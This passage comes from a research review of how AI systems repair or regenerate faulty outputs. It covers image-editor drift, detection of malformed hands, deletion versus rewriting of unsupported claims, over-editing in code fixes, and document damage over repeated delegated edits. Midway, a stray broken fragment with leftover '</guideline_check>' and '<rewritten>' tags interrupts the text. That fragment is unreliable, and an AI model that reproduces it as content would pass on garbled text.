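| 8 runs of 2 steps | 53.4% |
| 4 runs of 4 steps | 66.3% |
| 2 runs of 8 steps | 69.6% |
| 1 run of 16 steps | 69.2% |

Two runs often did best, probably because later edits in a run gain less than early ones and a second run provides another starting image in case the first is poor. The lead over a single run is small, however, and with a budget of eight calls the single run won, by 60.0% to 57.6%. In Olausson and colleagues' experiments with code, by contrast, extra first drafts helped more than extra revisions.

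The option to undo or restart contributed less than the edits themselves. Removing both actions lowered the success rate from 69.7% to 67.3%, while replacing the critic with a stronger model raised it to 74.0%. (Other systems train a model specifically to choose between refining and regenerating.)

### What repeated editing does to the rest of the picture

ConceptMix checks whether the requested things are present, so a picture can pass while its background deteriorates. Long runs of edits cause such deterioration. In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) told Nano Banana Pro to produce an exact replica of an image, fed the output back in, and repeated this 100 times. Visible noise appeared after about five to ten steps. When the model was told to add a piece of fruit to a table instead, the new fruit sometimes looked fresh while the background got worse.

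The damage extends beyond noise. An animated character's four eye colours became two within five steps. In one run of additions, the model failed to add an eighth apple three times in a row, although the count in its reasoning summary was eight. Asking it to remove the noise didn't help, and neither did keeping all the earlier, cleaner pictures in one conversation. Three other editors, including the open Qwen Image Edit, also degraded the pictures, each in its own way. The starting pictures were all AI-generated, so results might differ for photographs.

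A system could stop editing when quality drops if it had a reliable way to measure quality. Tang and colleagues tried 23 automatic measures that score a picture without comparing it to an original, and only two consistently detected the damage. BRISQUE, a popular measure, rated the noisy twentieth copy of a picture better than the clean version (−9.8 versus 34.1, where lower is better). The editor was also slow to detect the noise, which its reasoning summaries first mentioned after an average of 20 to 37 steps, depending on the picture.

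Comparing each picture with the one before can also mislead. Ye and colleagues measured how much the background changed at each edit, treating the pixels that changed least as background. For several editing models, this score improved from turn to turn even as the pictures moved further from the original. The researchers hypothesise that each redraw pulls the picture towards textures the model tends to produce, so later redraws change it less and the score rises.

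*MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing every picture with the first one. Its benchmark includes 100 sequences of eight edits, and a judge model scores each turn out of 10 for following the instruction and for keeping everything else consistent with the original. A separate score out of 5 for visual quality averages the two measures that worked for Tang and colleagues. The table shows how some of the editors' scores changed from the first turn to the eighth.

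| Editor | Following instructions | Consistency | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.75 → 8.83 | 9.79 → 7.51 | 4.17 → 4.05 |
| GPT Image 2 | 9.02 → 7.11 | 8.72 → 5.81 | 4.22 → 4.17 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 9.73 → 6.38 | 9.60 → 4.52 | 4.27 → 3.75 |
| Qwen-Image-MTEdit | 9.74 → 7.45 | 9.54 → 6.42 | 4.23 → 4.33 |
| Lance | 8.20 → 0.00 | 8.39 → 0.00 | 4.18 → 4.11 |

If either of the first two scores falls below 6, the sequence counts as failed and both scores are set to zero for the remaining turns. The averages therefore reflect both gradual drift and outright failure. For example, if a fifth of the sequences had failed and the rest averaged 9.4, the mean would be about 7.5, close to Nano Banana Pro's final consistency score.

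The penalty doesn't apply to visual quality, which changed surprisingly little. By the eighth turn Lance had failed every sequence, but its images scored almost as well for quality as they had at the start. The quality score probably doesn't reflect some of the damage, though, because Chen and colleagues report growing artefacts, such as marks in the sky, for most of the editors, including the commercial ones.

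### Training an editor to drift less

Some of the drift comes from how developers train editors. Some training data is made by running a commercial editor repeatedly on its own output, so the later examples already contain accumulated damage. Chen and colleagues instead had a commercial model draw four stages of an edit side by side on one canvas. They trained one copy of an editor on 10,000 sequences made this way and a second copy on 10,000 made by repeated editing. After eight turns, the first copy scored 4.22 for visual quality and the second scored 3.96.

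*ACEdit* (Dorfman, Goren and colleagues, 2026) addresses another cause, which is that editors learn from clean pictures but in use have to work on their own imperfect output. During training, an editor, FLUX.2 Klein, applied ten instructions in a row to its own pictures, and a second model, the teacher, corrected it at each turn. The teacher always worked from the original picture and all the instructions so far, so the editor's accumulated errors didn't affect the corrections.

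This choice of reference was essential, because the editor became less consistent than before this training when the teacher's reference was the editor's previous picture and the latest instruction. Teachers also tend to preserve whatever an instruction doesn't mention, including any damage in the picture.

Dorfman and colleagues tested the trained editor on 252 photographs, making ten local edits to each. Its consistency score from a judge model was 3.85 out of 5, up from 3.03 for the original editor. The distance between the final background and the original (0 means identical) fell from 0.351 to 0.254. The editor followed instructions about as well as before, so these gains did not come from skipping edits. The training took 4.4 hours on one graphics processor and adds no computation when the editor is in use.

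They also tried pasting back without a mask, by restoring every pixel that an edit had changed only slightly. This preserved unedited objects about as well as their own method, and the background distance was almost as low, at 0.264. But the consistency score was only 3.32, and remnants of earlier pictures showed through. In one scene, the restored pixels left pale, blocky patches on a wall.

The background distance of 0.254 is still far from zero, which would mean no change. Later edits can also undo earlier ones. In one sequence, an edit to make a hiker smile also removed the sunglasses that an earlier edit had added. Giving the editor the original picture at every turn raised consistency to 4.08 but made this problem worse, because recoloured objects went back to their old colours. The score for following instructions fell from 3.38 to 2.80. The method helps beyond the ten edits used in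 training, but its performance on much longer sequences is unknown.

Drift matters less if the edits keep replacing the subject and background, since there is little old detail to lose. When the background has to stay the same, the teacher's position suggests collecting the corrections and applying them to the original picture in a single edit. This avoids repeated redraws, although a long combined instruction may again contain more changes than the model can arrange in one pass.

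### Malformed hands and other local faults

Prompts rarely mention how many fingers a person should have, so a verifier that checks a picture against its prompt can miss a malformed hand. *SALART-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 general-purpose models could find such faults. For each of 475 faulty pictures, a model had to decide whether there was a fault, name the affected part, choose the box that contained it and pick the correct description. The test also included 356 real photographs without such faults. The table compares three of the models with people.

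| Evaluator | Faulty pictures flagged | All four answers right | Real photographs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 53.3% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 32.6% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 1.9% | 100% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |

A system that discards faulty pictures and generates new ones needs only the first answer. Patching also requires the location, and even the best model got at least one of the four answers wrong on nearly half the faulty pictures. A patch in the wrong place redraws a part that was fine and leaves the fault in place.

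False alarms are a problem for both approaches. Suppose 20 pictures in a batch of 100 have a fault, and Gemini 3.1 Pro flags faultless generated pictures as often as it flags real photographs. It would flag all 20 faulty pictures and about 40 of the 80 faultless ones, so about two-thirds of the repairs would be unnecessary.

Unnecessary repairs are risky because inpainting can create the kind of fault it is meant to remove. Zhang and colleagues used this to make part of their test set. They masked one region of a body in generated pictures and had an inpainting model fill it several times with different random noise. They kept 119 pictures in which the new region had a single obvious defect. These pictures show that a current inpainting model can ruin a region without changing the rest of the picture, but not how often this happens, because the team was looking for failures.

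Yu and Chan's system, Yuan, is an earlier attempt to automate the whole repair. One model finds the object named in a text prompt, another traces its outline to make a mask, and a third fills the masked area. The first masks often missed shadows, so the system can widen the mask and try again. If the result is still poor, it writes a new description and has an image generator redraw the picture. Yu and Chan chose a non-diffusion model for the filling step because they found that diffusion models often introduced inconsistencies.

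The published scores are weak evidence of how well this repairs artefacts. The task was removing objects, such as dogs, from photographs, and the three quality measures, including BRISQUE, are among those that failed Tang and colleagues' test. Yu and Chan report that hands still come out wrong and that the refinement sometimes adds content nobody asked for, which takes further rounds to remove.

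## How much damage does a repair do to text that was sound?

A patch can damage only the part it changes, so the harm it does to sound text depends mostly on how accurate the flags are. In the most detailed study of claim-by-claim repair, most of the flagged claims were ones that human annotators had not marked, and deleting every flagged claim removed more than a third of the text. A model that regenerates a whole document can also damage parts that nobody flagged, and this damage builds up over repeated edits. Hardly any research compares patched and rewritten text for coherence.

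Sound text can suffer in three ways:

- The system removes or alters it because the flag was wrong, or because the flagged part also contained something true.
- The repaired span no longer fits its surroundings. It might repeat a nearby sentence, for example, or break a sequence of steps.
- The model makes collateral changes outside the flagged part, which can happen in a revision but not in a true patch.

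*EditPropBench* (2026), a test of edits to scientific manuscripts, labels the sentences unrelated to the requested edit as protected and reports the share of them that the edit damaged. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of the original text that survives word for word. It notes that a higher share isn't always better, since a good revision may need to rewrite much of a document.

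### Deleting, replacing or rewriting flagged claims

Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three kinds of patch on the same answers. Their detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people have marked the passages that the source documents don't support. Software split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims, and a language model estimated the probability that the source supported each one. The researchers then tried to repair the 3,014 claims that scored below 0.5.

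Deletion removed all of these claims. Substitution replaced a claim with the passage from the source whose wording overlapped with it most. Rewriting had a model correct the claim, and tried substitution if the correction failed a check for unsupported content. Both of these methods deleted the claim if nothing passed the check. Three language models then judged whether each complete answer still contained anything unsupported. (Some figures in the table follow from others that the study reports.)

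| | No repair | Deletion | Substitution | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept or replaced | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | 74.8% | 80.1% |
| Answers still faulty, according to Qwen | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Answers still faulty, according to Llama | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Answers still faulty, according to Gemma | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

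Methods that kept more text left more answers faulty. Even the rewriting method deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 claims, because only 913 rewrites and 459 substitutions passed the check.

The order of the methods is more reliable than any single percentage, because all three judges ranked the methods the same way but gave widely different estimates of the improvement. Deletion reduced the share of faulty answers by 39 percentage points according to Qwen and by 4 according to Gemma. Qwen had also scored the claims, which may be why its estimate was the largest. Gemma marked almost everything as faulty, including 98% of the unrepaired answers that the human annotators considered clean.

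Much of the lost text was probably sound. The claim checker had a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 0.401 and a recall (the share of marked claims caught) of 0.858. At those rates, deletion removes about 27% of the claims that the annotators had accepted. Flagging only the claims that scored below 0.1 would have helped little, since precision would have risen to 0.464 while recall fell to 0.789.

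The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that annotators considered clean but that still reached the repair stage. Deletion kept 74.6% of the text in these answers and rewriting kept 90.0%. Some of the edits may have been justified, because annotators can miss unsupported claims, and the study can't separate justified edits from damage.

### What goes wrong inside a patch

Even a correct flag can cause sound text to be deleted if it covers too much. The checker gave the claim about the woman's arrest date and possible 15-year sentence a support probability of 0.00, so deleting the claim also removed the half that was supported. Splitting the claim in two would have avoided this.

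text's absence of any, so none needs fixing.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Deleting smaller units can leave more summaries uncorrected. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) includes an editor that can delete only entities, such as names. The editor kept the content of the original summaries almost intact but corrected relatively few of them.

Substitution can produce a sentence that is true but irrelevant. In an example from Mulakkayala and colleagues, an answer about a business included the claim "The ambiance is classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements." The source didn't support all of this, so the system replaced the claim with a sentence from the source, "Additionally, the menu is too scattered and overwhelming." The answer no longer mentioned the ambiance. The measures of kept text still counted the sentence as retained, and a judge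 that checks only for unsupported content has no reason to flag it. Rewriting the claim worked better here, producing "The ambiance is classy and casual."

In another answer, one step in a set of instructions named the "Default browser" section of a page, which was "Web browser" in the source. Rewriting corrected the name, deletion removed the step, and substitution pasted in the source's version with its "Step 4" label still attached.

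Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether the repaired answers were useful, complete, coherent or fluent. They also didn't regenerate whole answers, so their results compare patches with one another and with no repair, but not with regeneration.

### More accurate flags do less damage

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) come closer to comparing repair with regeneration in *HaloProbe*. They trained a detector to find objects that a model mentions in an image description but that aren't in the image. In one method, GPT-5 removed the flagged objects from a finished description and could adjust nearby words to keep the grammar correct. In the other, the detector guided the model as it wrote. At each step, the model produced five candidate continuations of 20 tokens, and the system kept the one that scored best. This is similar to best-of-N applied to short stretches of text.

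Neither removal nor guided writing was clearly better. With Qwen3-VL, one of the newer models in the test, about 25% of the original descriptions mentioned at least one absent object. Removal reduced this to 12–14%, depending on how the model had generated the description, and guided writing reduced it to 16%. With InternVL3.5, guided writing did slightly better, at 15% against 17–22% for removal.

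Removal did little damage to the rest of the description. With Qwen3-VL, the F1 score, which combines the accuracy of the objects mentioned with coverage of those present, stayed at about 74.5. Since accuracy had improved, the unchanged F1 score implies that the edits also deleted a few correct objects. The damage was probably small because each deletion removed one object instead of a whole claim, and because the flags were more accurate. The detector's published results on an older model imply that about three-quarters of its flags were correct, compared with 40% in Mulakkayala and colleagues' study. The scores only count objects, though, so they don't measure how well the edited descriptions read.

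### How deletion can improve a score

A system can appear more reliable only because it deletes more. Conformal filtering is a statistical method that sets how strictly to delete claims so that a chosen share of answers contains nothing unsupported. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested it on two models and three sets of questions. Before filtering, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported. With a target of 95%, filtering raised this share to 96% to 97%, but only 10% to 51% of answers had any content left, and 4% to 31% of claims survived.

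*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) explains that the headline figure can mislead because an empty answer counts, by convention, as fully supported. Suppose a system deletes everything from 60% of its answers, and 75% of the rest are fully supported. Its score is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.75, or 90%, even though a quarter of the non-empty answers contain something unsupported.

### Changes that nobody asked for

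Models often change text that has nothing wrong with it. *CLFEC* (2026) tested how well models correct professional Chinese writing and included paragraphs without errors. With one method, DeepSeek-V3.2 made 1.15 edits per 100 characters in the error-free paragraphs, more than the 0.72 that paragraphs with a mixture of errors needed. Having the model work as an agent reduced the unnecessary edits to 0.39 per 100 characters.

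Collateral change is easier to measure in code, because researchers can plant a fault and know the smallest change that will correct it. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted faults in 400 short Python functions and asked models to fix them. These were revisions, since each model saw the faulty function and could rewrite all of it. The researchers measured unnecessary change as:

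E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

C is the faulty function, G is the smallest correct fix and M is the model's version. The distance d is the number of token edits needed to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. A value of zero means the model changed no more than necessary.

No function needed changes to more than two lines, but the average excess among repairs that passed the tests was 0.195. In one case, changing one line was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and other processing that the tests didn't require.

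Zhu and colleagues then added an instruction to "keep as much of the original code as possible". The average excess fell to 0.131, and the share of functions that passed their tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5's excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159 at a high reasoning setting, while Claude Opus 4.7 made small edits with or without the instruction.

In an audit of 100 repairs with high excess scores, 82% of the cases that the auditors could decide contained unnecessary edits. The others were valid alternative fixes, so a large change isn't always a bad one. All of these repairs passed the tests, so the figures measure how much sound code the models changed, not how much they broke. This over-editing is the opposite of the anchoring that Verma found in small models.

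### What happens to a document after 20 edits?

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how damage accumulates. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields, including recipes, subtitles, accounting ledgers and Python code. Every edit comes with an instruction that reverses it. For example, a model splits a charity's ledger into files by expense type and then, in a new session, merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would restore the original ledger, so any difference in content is damage.

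Each test consisted of ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. After each round trip, software extracted the document's content and compared it with the original. For a recipe, it compared the ingredients, quantities, steps and tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg didn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowered the score sharply. The table shows the average scores of four of the 19 models, where 100 means all the content survived.

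| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average. Python was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98 after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. (The same method applied to pictures gave far worse results, in line with the drift that image editors show.)

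Most of the damage came in sudden drops, although the averages suggest a steady decline. Single round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the total loss. Over 20 edits, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT 5.4's had at least one such drop. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest mainly altered it, which a reader is less likely to notice. Longer documents were also damaged more, with GPT 5.4 scoring 91.4 after 20 edits to documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000.

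A model could score well on a round trip by leaving the document unchanged. Laban and colleagues checked for this and found that models had carried out the instruction at least partly in 94% of the steps. But about one step in six was only partly complete, and a partial edit is easier to reverse, so the scores may understate the damage.

DELEGATE-52 tests broad edits that reorganise or convert whole documents, not repairs to flagged faults. In an analysis of GPT 5.2's results, tasks that restructured the whole document, such as splitting and merging, did more damage than local ones. Correcting one flagged sentence should therefore be safer, provided that the model doesn't also have to write out the rest of the document.

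### Why file and code tools did not help

In the main test, models wrote out the complete files. Laban and colleagues thought tools might reduce the damage by letting models change only what was necessary, so they gave four GPT models tools to read and write files and run code. All four did worse with them. GPT 5.4's final score fell from 71.5 to 68.3, and GPT 4.1's from 49.5 to 40.4.

One reason is that the models often rewrote files even when they had an alternative. GPT 5.4 made 49% of its edits by writing files, 45% by running code, and the rest by doing both. For GPT 4.1, the first two figures were 75% and 10%. The models also read two to five times as much text when they worked with tools. The result shows that access to tools isn't enough, but it is weak evidence about patches, because the models made few edits that left the rest of a file untouched.

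Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a response to discussion of the paper, describes the benchmark as a stress test and says that the simple tool setup doesn't represent production systems, which can check the work between steps. It reports losses of 19% to 34% for strong models, and less than 1% on average for Python.

The figures are also likely out of date. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o scored 14.7 after 20 edits, while GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5. Newer models probably do better still, but no published rerun appears to include them.

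### Limiting what an edit can touch

Ordinary code can prevent collateral change by copying the unflagged text so that a model doesn't have to. *ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2025) corrects image descriptions this way. One model lists the faulty words, code marks them in the original text, and a second model reviews the marks and suggests replacements. In earlier systems, a model had to copy the whole sentence while inserting the marks, and a single mistake could spoil the output.

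*RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead limits what a model may change in documents written in LaTeX, a typesetting language common in scientific publishing. Before an edit, one model turns the user's request into a contract, which another model reviews. The contract lists the files that may change, the maximum number of changed lines and the passages that must remain. For a request to change a paper's title, a suitable contract allows two changed lines in one file and protects the author's name and two section labels. Software blocks any edit that breaks the contract. It also blocks any edit based on an old version of the document, because such an edit could erase a co-author's work.

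The researchers tested this with three small models and planted faults in the edits to see which would get through:

| Method | Tasks completed | Planted faults that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Ordinary patch | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Patch tied to the file's current content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
| Contract from one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

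These figures are descriptive, because a setup failure in one run left the planned statistical test inconclusive. They also don't show how often models cause damage by themselves, since the researchers planted the faults. But they show that a patch format alone is weak protection, because a patch can still contain a harmful edit and the software needs a rule that would reject it.

Using short scientific manuscripts, *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) compares one-line edits with section rewrites from a script that changed an unrelated fact every time. The edits preserved the fact in all 192 cases and the rewrites preserved it in none. Because the script guaranteed the second result, the comparison isn't evidence about how models behave. Yang works for the company whose writing product uses the method.

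A second experiment is more informative because a model, Qwen3.7-plus, proposed the one-line edits. The system accepted 75% of them. In every rejected edit, the model had tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the format didn't allow. Extra instructions on how to delete a line raised acceptance to 100%, but only 85% of those edits passed a strict check that the fault was gone.

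One accepted edit replaced an invented citation with a real one that belonged to a different sentence. The automatic check confirmed that the reference existed in the document, but not that it supported the claim beside it. A patch can therefore leave all other text unchanged and still not fit the text around it.

### Does the edited text still read well?

Few studies compare the coherence of patched and fully rewritten text, partly because coherence is hard to measure. Wada and colleagues point out that common automatic scores compare whole sentences, so a small edit barely affects the result when most of the words are unchanged. Such a score could miss an out-of-place sentence, such as one about a menu in a paragraph about ambiance.

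*Reviser* (2026), the closest direct comparison, trained one model to edit a draft through cursor actions and another to write out the whole draft again. The two models had the same training data and number of training steps but different starting models. On a general editing test, the editing model's SARI score was 7.2 points higher at 100 million parameters and 4.5 points higher at 300 million. SARI compares the words a system adds, keeps and deletes with those in reference edits.

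The editing model's lead came from tasks that asked for more neutral wording, where the rewriting model changed text it should have kept. Even on those tasks, the larger editing model scored 68.7, slightly below the 69.1 for returning the original unchanged. The rewriting model was better at correcting grammar, and the two tied on JFLEG, a test of fluency. An AI judge preferred the editing model's work 59% of the time at the smaller size and 51% at the larger. Both models are tiny by today's standards, and SARI doesn't measure coherence, so the results may not apply to current systems.

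Human readers in Yang's experiment rated the prose of the one-line edits and the rewritten sections almost equally, at 3.97 and 4.00 out of 5. But there were only two readers, one of whom was Yang. The texts were also very short, and scripts had produced both versions of each.

Removing one claim from a chain of reasoning can leave later claims without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) selects claims to keep based on these links. It reached 90% factuality while retaining close to 80% of the claims, and the results were more legible than when it filtered each claim separately.

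Mulakkayala and colleagues recommend a study in which several people rate the unrepaired answers and all three kinds of patch without knowing which is which. Adding newly generated answers to the same questions would supply the missing comparison between patching and regenerating.

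## What if the fault reaches beyond the flagged part?

If other parts of the output relied on the flagged part and are now false, or if the fault has an uncorrected cause elsewhere, patching only the flagged part leaves other errors in place and may create a contradiction. Regenerating everything from the first wrong step removes the errors built on that step. In experiments on reasoning, this worked much better when the system had the location of that step. But a regenerated output can repeat the original mistake, because the model and the request haven't changed.

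### Mapping what relies on what

A dependency graph shows how far a fault can spread. Each node is a unit of the output, such as a sentence or a function, and an arrow runs from each unit to those that rely on it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a paper on models that score reasoning steps, represents reasoning as this kind of graph. A node is faulty if its result is false or doesn't follow from the nodes it relies on.

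The invented vaccine summary has this structure:

| Sentence | Relies on | After the date changes to 8 March |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The cooling unit failed | The log | Still true |
| 2. The failure began on 3 March | Sentence 1 and the log | Corrected |
| 3. Staff moved the stock on 9 March | The log | Still true |
| 4. The vaccine can stay uncooled for two days | The storage rules | Still true |
| 5. The stock is unusable | Sentences 2, 3 and 4 | False, since the stock was uncooled for one day and not six |

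Only sentence five relies on the date, so it is the only other sentence to recheck. If the date in the log had been 5 March, the stock would have spent four days without cooling. Sentence five would still have been true, and the patch would have been enough.

After a patch, a system should follow the arrows forwards and recheck each unit it reaches, stopping on any path where a unit needs no change. It also has to look backwards for whatever produced the fault. Suppose the model took "3 March" from the wrong row of the log, which recorded a routine inspection, and also took a technician's name from that row. The summary then has three related problems:

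- The order to destroy the stock is a consequence of the false date.
- The misread row is the cause of the false date, and it doesn't appear in the summary at all.
- The wrong name is a sibling of the false date, meaning that the same mistake produced both.

No arrow connects the name to the date, so rechecking everything that relies on the date would not find it. An evaluator that compares only dates would miss it too. (Redaction has a similar problem, since unflagged text can let a reader infer a private detail that a patch removed.)

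Backtracking handles a fault's consequences without a graph, provided they come after the fault. In the summary, it would also discard sentences three and four, which don't rely on the date. It would also miss an earlier consequence, such as a headline announcing that the stock must be destroyed.

### Later claims built on an early error

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed false figures through a chain of four AI agents that wrote financial reports. The first agent extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a narrative, and the fourth reviewed it. Each agent after the first received only the previous agent's text.

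In their example, the first agent's output gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second agent calculates a rise of 8.3%, the third attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the fourth approves the report. If the second agent calculated correctly from the false figure, the previous year's cost was about $65.7 billion, so the cost actually fell by about 4%. Patching only the dollar amount would leave a false rise and an invented explanation for it.

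Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures in the first agent's output. GPT-4o, working without the source documents, flagged 72.0% of them at that stage, 60.4% after the calculations and 50.9% in the final report. Some of this decline may be because later agents dropped some of the false figures. In a second pipeline with no checks, only 60.7% of the planted errors remained at the end.

Checking the figures after every agent and passing corrections to the next one reduced error survival to 16.2%. Checking only the final report left it at 58.4%, but that comparison is uninformative because the final check could only detect errors. The early checks caught 266 errors. In 87 of these cases, the next agent left out the false figure but didn't use the correct one, which left a gap in the report. A correction has to reach the units that rely on it, and a note to the next agent often wasn't enough.

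A single model can also build on its own errors, as Zhang and colleagues showed with GPT-4's false factorisation. In newer models, a common type of detector is worse at finding these later errors than the first one. Chakrabarti tested semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ, on the assumption that a model's answers vary more when it is guessing. On four Qwen3 models, scores were 28–34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run. There were also more of these follow-on claims, 10,900 compared with 2,858 first claims. Such a detector would tend to flag the start of a run and miss the rest.

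Reasoning before answering gives only partial protection. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long sequences of simple steps and found that past errors made new ones more likely. Removing older turns from the prompt improved performance, while telling the model to check itself did not fully solve the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarises these experiments, larger models had the same weakness, but a "thinking" mode removed it.

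An error inside the reasoning itself can still greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the written conclusions of correct solutions to competition problems and gave them back to two reasoning models as the first step of a new attempt. In one version, they changed the answer in that step by 1 or 10. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached the right answer 94.8% of the time from the correct step and 28.5% from the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%.

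Liao and colleagues also built a test of 53 hard problems with faulty first steps. Most of the eight models scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower than when they started from the problem alone. The largest, Qwen3-235B, showed no drop, so scale may help. They could not run the same test properly on closed commercial models, which don't let users insert text into the model's reasoning.

In medicine, *MedBench v5* (2026) found that once an unsupported claim had entered a case, three models tended to keep it across turns and reuse it in their diagnoses. Evidence that explicitly contradicted the claim sometimes made them more cautious but did not reliably stop them from keeping or reusing it.

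### When the feedback repeats the error

A model that critiques an output can also be misled by it. Zhao, Yu and colleagues studied this in descriptions of images, sound and video in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026). In one example, a person is wakeboarding with no boat visible, but the model writes that the tow rope is attached to a boat. If the same model then checks this description against the image, the description may lead it to accept that claim.

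Their method, TIGER, keeps the two apart:

1. The model lists the facts in the input as triples, such as (car, is, red), before it writes any description.
2. It writes a description, then separately lists the facts in that text.
3. Software compares the two lists and gives each claim in the description a risk score.
4. The model receives the input, its description and the riskiest claims, and writes the description again.
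5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat from the new description, for five rounds in the main image test.

The model writes the whole text again, so this is revision, although the paper calls it local repair. The model is prompted to leave other claims alone except for small edits that keep the text coherent, but nothing enforces this.

The risk score of a claim *f* is:

r(f) = (1 − s(f)) + λ × c(f)

Here *s* is how well the input facts support the claim, *c* is how strongly one of them contradicts it, and λ sets the weight of contradictions. The software also builds a graph that links claims about the same entity, and a claim can gain support from its neighbours. For example, if a claim has support of 0.2, a claim one link away has 0.9, and support halves with each link, the first claim's support rises to 0.45. This prevents false alarms when the model's list of input facts is incomplete, but it can also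 make a false claim about a real object look safer.

These links do not show which claims rely on which. In the vaccine summary, they would connect sentences three and five, which both mention the stock, but would not connect the date to the conclusion that depends on it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that triples are less suited to causal content. TIGER can find several unsupported claims, but it has no specific way to trace how correcting one claim affects others.

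They tested four versions on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, with the model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B:

| Feedback before each revision | Rate of absent objects | Similarity to human captions |
|---|---|---|
| None, since the model did not revise | 0.070 | 0.588 |
| Critique by a model that saw the image and description together | 0.080 | 0.528 |
| Separate fact lists, without ranking | About 0.070 | 0.603 |
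| Separate fact lists, with risk ranking (TIGER) | 0.050 | 0.643 |

The evidence here that ordinary self-correction amplifies hallucinations is modest. The increase from 0.070 to 0.080 is about as large as the variation between repeated runs of the unrevised model (0.008), although similarity to human captions fell much more. A test of the mechanism is also consistent with amplification. On 1,000 images that lacked an object common in such scenes, the ordinary critique mentioned the absent object 5% of the time, and TIGER's feedback did so 2% of the time.

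Best-of-N did not reliably do better than a single description. Its rate of absent objects was 0.060, 0.080 or 0.130, depending on the scorer used to pick the winner. TIGER also reduced the rate by 38–67% on three commercial models, including GPT-5.5. With Qwen, TIGER took 199 seconds per image, compared with 38.5 seconds for one description.

In another test, the model wrote reports on five disasters from social media posts, news and images. Average precision, the share of claims that matched facts chosen by human assessors, rose from 0.65 to 0.96. Recall, the share of those facts that the reports covered, rose from 0.60 to 0.65, so the model did not gain precision just by deleting claims. Five reports are a small sample, though.

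Zhao and colleagues also derive a limit on what repeated revision can guarantee. Under their assumptions, the expected total risk after T rounds is at most:

(1 − αε)^T × R₀ + (β + ξ) / (αε)

R₀ is the starting risk, α is the share of claims selected in each round, and ε is how much progress each repair makes. β is the new risk from side effects, and ξ is the loss when the model extracts the facts. If α is 0.25 and ε is 0.8, the first term shrinks by a fifth each round, but the second stays at five times the sum of β and ξ. More rounds can't bring the guarantee below that second term, so even small side effects matter.

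### Backtracking to the first wrong step

In step-by-step reasoning, later steps usually build on earlier ones, so the first wrong step is the natural place to restart. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, measured how much it helps to know where that step is. They used solutions by PaLM 2, then a leading Google model, in which people or software had marked the first logical error. They kept everything before the error and had the model generate a different version of the wrong step, then complete the solution. For comparison, they also restarted from randomly chosen steps.

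| Task | Wrong answers corrected, known location | Wrong answers corrected, random location | Right answers lost, known location | Right answers lost, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
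| Completing bracket sequences | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Knowing the location increased the number of corrections by 70% to 250%. The random restarts also corrected some answers, which shows how much a second try alone helps.

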